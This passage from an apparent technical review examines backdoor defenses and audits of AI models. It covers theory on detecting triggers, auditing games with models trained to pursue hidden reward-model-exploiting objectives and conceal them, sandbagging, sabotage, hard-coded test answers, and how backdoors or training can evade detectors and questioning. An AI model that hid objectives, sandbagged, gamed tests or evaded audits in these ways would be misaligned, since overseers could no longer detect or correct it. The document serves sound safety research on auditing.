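Suppose every tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the backdoor alters fewer than one input in 10 billion, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. A clean tree sends at most 1% of random inputs to leaves that deep, since each receives less than 0.001% of them. If the trigger reached a leaf of depth 16 or less in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two paths would together check at most 32 bits, so at least one input in 4.3 billion would follow both. The trees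 would disagree on all of those inputs, which is more than the backdoor may alter. The trigger therefore almost always reaches a deep leaf in the backdoored tree, and the defender wins at least 99% of games without testing the tree on any other input.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense *mechanistic* if it examines how a function computes its answer, as this one does. They hope mechanistic defenses would transfer better to deceptive alignment, but they have few examples. One obstacle is that the same function can have many descriptions. They present a logical formula with a backdoor that fires on a single input, yet every step of the formula receives only common combinations of values. The rare combination appears only when the formula is rewritten in an equivalent form.

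Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes of functions have no efficient defense at all.

### The complexity of a class and of one function

VC dimension is a form of expressive capacity, so it is the same for every network with a given architecture. A class with a VC dimension of a billion also contains the function that always answers 0. An auditor who finds that a particular model has few linear regions or a low LLC can't substitute either number for d.

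A measurement could help if it enforced a limit on the class. Suppose inputs lie on a line, and a supplier promises a classifier whose answer changes at most 99 times along it. The class of all such classifiers has a VC dimension of 100. An auditor could reject any model with more changes and apply the theorem with d = 100 to the rest, even if the architecture could express far more. But the count would have to be exact, since a backdoor might add only two changes, very close together. Exact counts are infeasible for image classifiers and language models.

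In an appendix to the full version of the paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues come closer to a guarantee for a single function. The defender there samples a function h near the function f′ under test, with probability proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m · |h − f′|)

where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, P is a probability distribution chosen in advance, and m controls how close h stays to f′. The defender accepts if h and f′ agree on the suspicious input.

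This defense fails with probability at most

e^(2mε) · ln(1/P(f)) / m

where P(f) is the probability that P gives the original function. If P(f) is 2⁻⁵⁰, ε is one in a million and m is 250,000, the defense fails at most about 0.02% of the time, however high the VC dimension of the class. In this bound, a function is simple if P makes it likely.

The defender doesn't have the original function, but can estimate how often the sampled functions disagree with f′ on ordinary inputs. With the same ε and m, an average disagreement of 0.1% would limit the chance of failure to about 0.3%. The average disagreement is a measurement of one function and, unlike the usual complexity measures, has a proven connection to backdoor detection. The proof still assumes a random trigger and a known limit on ε.

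Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical for a large network. The appendix suggests approximating it by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, which is similar to how Lyons Keenan and colleagues sample weights for their detector. The proof doesn't cover this approximation, and rescaling the layers changes the effect of noise of a fixed size.

Other theoretical work relates defense to the task rather than the trained model. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that a quantity called memorization capacity determines how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors planted through training data. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods rely on a pattern in the correct answers, such as a nearly linear one,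 so they can work even if an attacker chose the model.

### Triggers learned from poisoned labels

Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose any function in the class, but many real attackers can only poison training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the cryptographic obstacle doesn't arise if the rule that defines the trigger enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training then has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and recover the rule equally well.

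Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, but on new lists both they and the defender's models did no better than chance.

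This approach uses the number of examples needed to learn one particular rule instead of the VC dimension, which Kaneko considers too loose a guide for large language models. When a trigger required several phrases to appear together, attacker and defender both needed more examples as the number of phrases rose. The numbers they typically needed stayed within one step of each other on a scale that roughly tripled at each step.

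The defender in these experiments had labeled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko also tried to get such examples from the backdoored model with an automated search. This worked as well as true labels for triggers of one or two phrases, but with ten phrases most runs failed to recover the rule accurately from 10,000 examples. The search was also given the response that the backdoor produced, which an auditor looking for unknown behavior wouldn't have.

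## Complexity measures in an audit of a model with a hidden objective

A safety auditor has to find out what a whole model does wrong and why, whereas the defender in Christiano and colleagues' theorem only has to accept or reject one input. Researchers practice such audits in *auditing games*, in which one team trains models with secret flaws and another team investigates them. None of the games and benchmarks described below relied on a complexity measure, and recent requirements and proposals for audits don't include one. A single complexity score is a poor basis for passing or failing a model, but comparing complexity within one model may help an auditor decide what to examine.

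### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The objective concerned *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human raters. Reward models have biases, and a language model can earn higher scores by exploiting them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training:

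1. The model read synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
2. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit the biases, except for a few that the researchers held back as a test.
3. Further training taught it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

In the replication, the model also exploited the biases held back from the second stage. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, rather than separate behaviors.

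Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it through an API. The successful teams used methods that do not measure complexity. They searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret.

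Unlike a model with a backdoor that has a rare trigger, this model often showed its odd behavior in plain view, because it exploited the biases when answering ordinary requests. The teams had to find the common cause of dozens of odd habits, which a complexity score can't identify. It's also unclear whether the score should be high or low, since one objective that explains fifty habits might be simpler than fifty unrelated habits.

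Access to the training data and the model's internals was also key to the successes of AI agents that played the game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and interpreting its activations. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

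### Benchmarks of auditing tools

One game can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in an examination if any of its ten final guesses described the behavior.

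The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped on some models, but one that steered the model toward honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models. None of the 13 sets of tools included a complexity measure.

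Even informative tools often failed to help the investigator. One model cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. A complexity score would have given it less useful information than those features did.

False alarms were the main problem in an auditing game on *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals its abilities during testing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors two sandbagging models and three benign ones. The team that made the models gave some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly and had flagged all three benign ones as sandbagging.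 With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried *fuzzing*, which adds random noise inside a model and checks whether its test performance changes. Fuzzing is related to average-case sharpness, but its purpose is to find hidden abilities rather than to measure how fast the loss rises. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the auditors win.

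Anthropic's own audit did better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all five within two hours. Only one saboteur stood out in average scores over thousands of test conversations. The human caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which had little effect on the averages.

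### What audits are asked to establish

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 to "monitor model safety" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By the same date, the companies are also due to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, partly to ensure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published commitments don't specify a complexity measure or any other technical test.

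The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter calls for evaluations throughout a model's life and often for methods that are at least state of the art. Its examples of such methods include benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior), but no complexity measures.

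The final code also made independent external evaluation mandatory for companies that sign it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The exemption depends partly on the two models having comparable benchmark scores, so the Timaeus researchers' warning that models with equal scores can differ internally applies directly to it. But a difference in complexity wouldn't show that the new model was less safe.

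*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It defines four levels of assurance, with rough cost estimates. The last column of the table shows how its access rules apply to the measures that need the model's weights.

| Level | Typical access to the model | Estimated cost | Weight-space measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions, including output scores | $300,000 to $600,000 | Impossible |
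| 2 | Partial access to internals, plus some training data | $1 million or more | Possible only if the access covers weights or gradients |
| 3 | Full access to weights and training data | Several million dollars a year | Possible |
| 4 | As level 3, plus checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. So in the audits feasible now, the auditor may be unable to compute sharpness or a local learning coefficient (LLC).

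They list no complexity measure among the methods for the four levels, which include interpretability research and statistical signatures to check whether the audited model is the deployed one. One of their sample conclusions is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A complexity score would need an established link to that behavior to support such a conclusion.

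### What an alarm is worth

Suppose such a link existed, and a scanner correctly classified 87.5% of backdoored models and 87.5% of clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, 80 of 8,000 models would be backdoored, and the scanner would flag 70 of them and miss 10. It would also flag 990 of the 7,920 clean models, so only 70 of its 1,060 flags, or about 6.6%, would be correct. Of the 6,940 models that passed, 10 would have a backdoor, or about 1 in 700.

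The 87.5% figure comes from Su and colleagues' tests of their map-based scanner on downloaded CIFAR-10 networks. The equal error rates are an assumption, and so is the prevalence, since nobody knows how many released models have backdoors.

With these error rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 7 (87.5 divided by 12.5), and a pass divides them by 7. The table shows how much the result depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test.

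| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is right | Risk that remains after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44% | 1 in 64 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6% | About 1 in 700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | About 1 in 70,000 |

In the bottom row, the risk after a pass is low mostly because of the assumption that backdoors are rare. The risk was only 1 in 10,000 before the scan.

A better scanner helps a great deal. HTell caught 99.03% of backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean ones. If one model in 100 were backdoored, about 32% of its alarms would be right, and a model that passed would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being backdoored. Running a second scanner also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two independent 87.5% scanners both flagged a model, they would be right 33% of the time. But scanners that look for similar signs will tend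 to make mistakes on the same models.

An auditor cannot count how often frontier models have hidden objectives, because there is no population to count from. The auditor has to choose a starting probability by judgment and should state it, since two auditors who start from different probabilities could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same scan result.

### What each measure requires

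The measures differ widely in what an auditor needs to use them. The times in the table come from the published experiments, which used models far smaller than frontier models.

| Measure | Access to the model | Data | Comparison models | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions along a path | Weights | Inputs to start from | Networks of similar size and design | Low for a path, infeasible for the whole input space |
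| Absolute deviation | Outputs, including for blended inputs | Inputs to join by paths | Networks of similar design | Low |
| Sharpness | Weights | Examples, usually with correct answers | Models trained in a similar way | From a few loss calculations to many Hessian probes |
| LLC | Weights | Examples on which to compute the loss | Models or checkpoints measured with the same settings | Thousands of steps, each with a gradient |
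| Curvature around an input | Weights | The example being tested | None, if the auditor only ranks examples | About 11 gradients per example |
| Maps of decision regions | Predicted classes only | 60 clean images | Clean and backdoored networks, to set a threshold | About 36 seconds for a small classifier |
| Random inputs to the head (HTell) | The last layers | None | 570 networks in the published calibration | About 13 milliseconds, after calibration |
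| Functional attribution | Weights | A trusted set and a suspicious input | None | 12 to 26 seconds per prompt for models with 2 to 8 billion weights |

None of these measures requires the full training set, which makes them attractive to an outside auditor. But only absolute deviation and the maps of decision regions can work from outputs alone, and both need blended inputs, which an ordinary language model API doesn't accept.

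To estimate the LLC, an auditor needs hardware that can hold the whole model and its gradients, which in practice probably means using the developer's machines. Getting this access may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation, since a walk of a few thousand steps is short compared with training a large model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should receive enough computing power for their work, in secure environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests.

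### A threshold for one model

The comparison models are often the most expensive item in the table. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among a sample of clean models. To be 95% confident that this threshold would flag at most 5% of all clean models, the auditor needs a sample of 59. With a sample of six, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it would flag at most 39%.

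Even these figures assume that the clean models are a random sample of models like the suspect model. Six frontier models from six companies would differ in size, architecture and training method, and any of these can change a complexity score more than a hidden objective does. A large set of small models would cost less, but the auditor would have to assume that normal scores don't change with model size.

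The audits described above show how much the results depend on the choice of comparison model. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had a weaker model they knew to be benign, but still flagged every benign suspect. Treutlein and colleagues' benign models, experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored much worse on average than the released version, so a threshold based on the released version could have flagged all five models in the game. Treutlein and colleagues caution that their scores are meaningful only in relative comparisons.

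In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) distinguishes three standards a score might meet. A *predictive* score correlates with the outcome. A *mechanistic* score measures something the outcome depends on, so changing that thing changes the outcome. A *deployable* score has a fixed threshold with a stated miss rate on an unfamiliar model. Most evidence for complexity measures concerns prediction, but an auditor with one model needs a deployable score.

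Madl's experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait that those outputs never mention, show how much the standards can differ. Before training, Madl measured how closely the direction of the new model's first update would match the direction the other model had moved when it learned the trait. This score predicted transfer with an AUROC of 0.997 in small networks. For traits tied to a single token in Qwen language models, it did no better than chance, so an auditor who trusted a low score there would have been falsely reassured.

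An auditor can get a reference population without other frontier models. Madl's software for finding suspicious tokens compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, and uses harmless fine-tuned copies to set its alarm rate. An auditor could make dozens of such copies of a modest model, but could not train dozens of frontier models from scratch. Other methods make the comparison within the suspect model. Neural Cleanse compares each class with the model's other classes, and functional attribution compares a suspicious input with trusted ones.

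### Training against a measure

Once auditors use a measure to decide whether a model passes, developers have a reason to improve the number directly. Brundage and colleagues cite this problem, known as *Goodhart's law*, as a risk for AI auditing in general.

A developer could change raw sharpness without any training, by rescaling the layers. For measures that are harder to manipulate, a developer could add a penalty to the training loss. If the penalty were the average complexity around ordinary inputs, training would simplify the function around those inputs and lower the score. But removing a behavior that appears on one input in a million would barely reduce the penalty, so the hidden behavior would remain.

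A developer can mislead an audit based on sharpness without intending to. Sharpness-aware minimization, which developers use to improve accuracy, also tends to make models flatter. If the auditor set a threshold using models trained without it, a model trained with it would look unusually safe for a reason unrelated to hidden behavior.

The experiments with HTell suggest how large the effect could be. When Yu and colleagues designed backdoors to evade it, the detection rate fell to 5% in the worst case. If one model in 100 had a backdoor of this kind, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.11%, a model that passed the scan would still have about a 1 in 103 chance of having the backdoor, barely lower than the 1 in 100 chance before the scan.

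Keeping the exact test secret may give only limited protection. In their replication of the auditing game, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning by an automated interviewer. They then had it write the user's next message or continue a text about "the assistant", two methods that the training had not covered. In the original game, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In the replication, both worked before the training but almost never afterward. Training against one sharpness measure could similarly affect others, although nobody has tested this in an auditing game.

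However, evading detection can weaken a backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoor to avoid their detector, the backdoor stopped working on at least half of the triggered prompts. A measure that attackers can evade only by weakening their backdoor has some value even if they know about it. That value is hard to estimate for complexity measures, because few researchers have tested them against an attacker who tries to evade them.

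### Comparisons within one model

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by comparing checkpoints of the same model, because the architecture stays fixed and the auditor can use the same data and settings each time. Suppose the estimated LLC usually changes by less than 2% between neighboring checkpoints, but rises by 15% between the 41st and the 42nd. The auditor could ask what changed in training between them and test both for new behavior. Brundage and colleagues include access to several checkpoints even at level 1, but estimating the LLC would also require the checkpoints' weights.

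A jump would be a reason to investigate rather than evidence of a hidden objective, since a new learning rate or a new kind of training data could also cause one. The absence of a jump would be little evidence against a hidden objective, because a behavior can develop gradually or affect too few inputs to noticeably change the estimate. The auditor also depends on the developer to supply genuine checkpoints.

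An auditor could also use per-example complexity scores to rank inputs for closer inspection, much as Treutlein and colleagues' auditor started with the highest-scoring conversations. A poor ranking wastes time, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the model passes the audit.

The wasted time can still affect whether an audit succeeds. In AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues provided their investigator with summaries of the most concerning conversations that another auditing program had found. Its success rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41 on models that deferred to users' mistakes, but fell from 60 to 37 on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, because it relied on the summaries and explored less by itself. An auditor who uses a complexity ranking should therefore spend part of the time on inputs that the ranking did not select.

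The third use is to check a supplier's claim about fine-tuning. If a supplier says that it adapted a public model using only medical textbooks, the auditor can compare the adapted model's weights with the public model's. Comparing activations can reveal more about the training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than methods that used only prompts.

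A complexity measure might add something if the auditor suspects that the supplier also trained on particular patient records. The per-sample LLC alone may not separate memorized records from unusual ones, but the auditor can use the public model as a control. An unusual record should score high in both models, while a record memorized during fine-tuning should score higher in the fine-tuned model than in the public one. The auditor could compare this change in score with the change for similar records that the supplier could not have had. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure in an audit.
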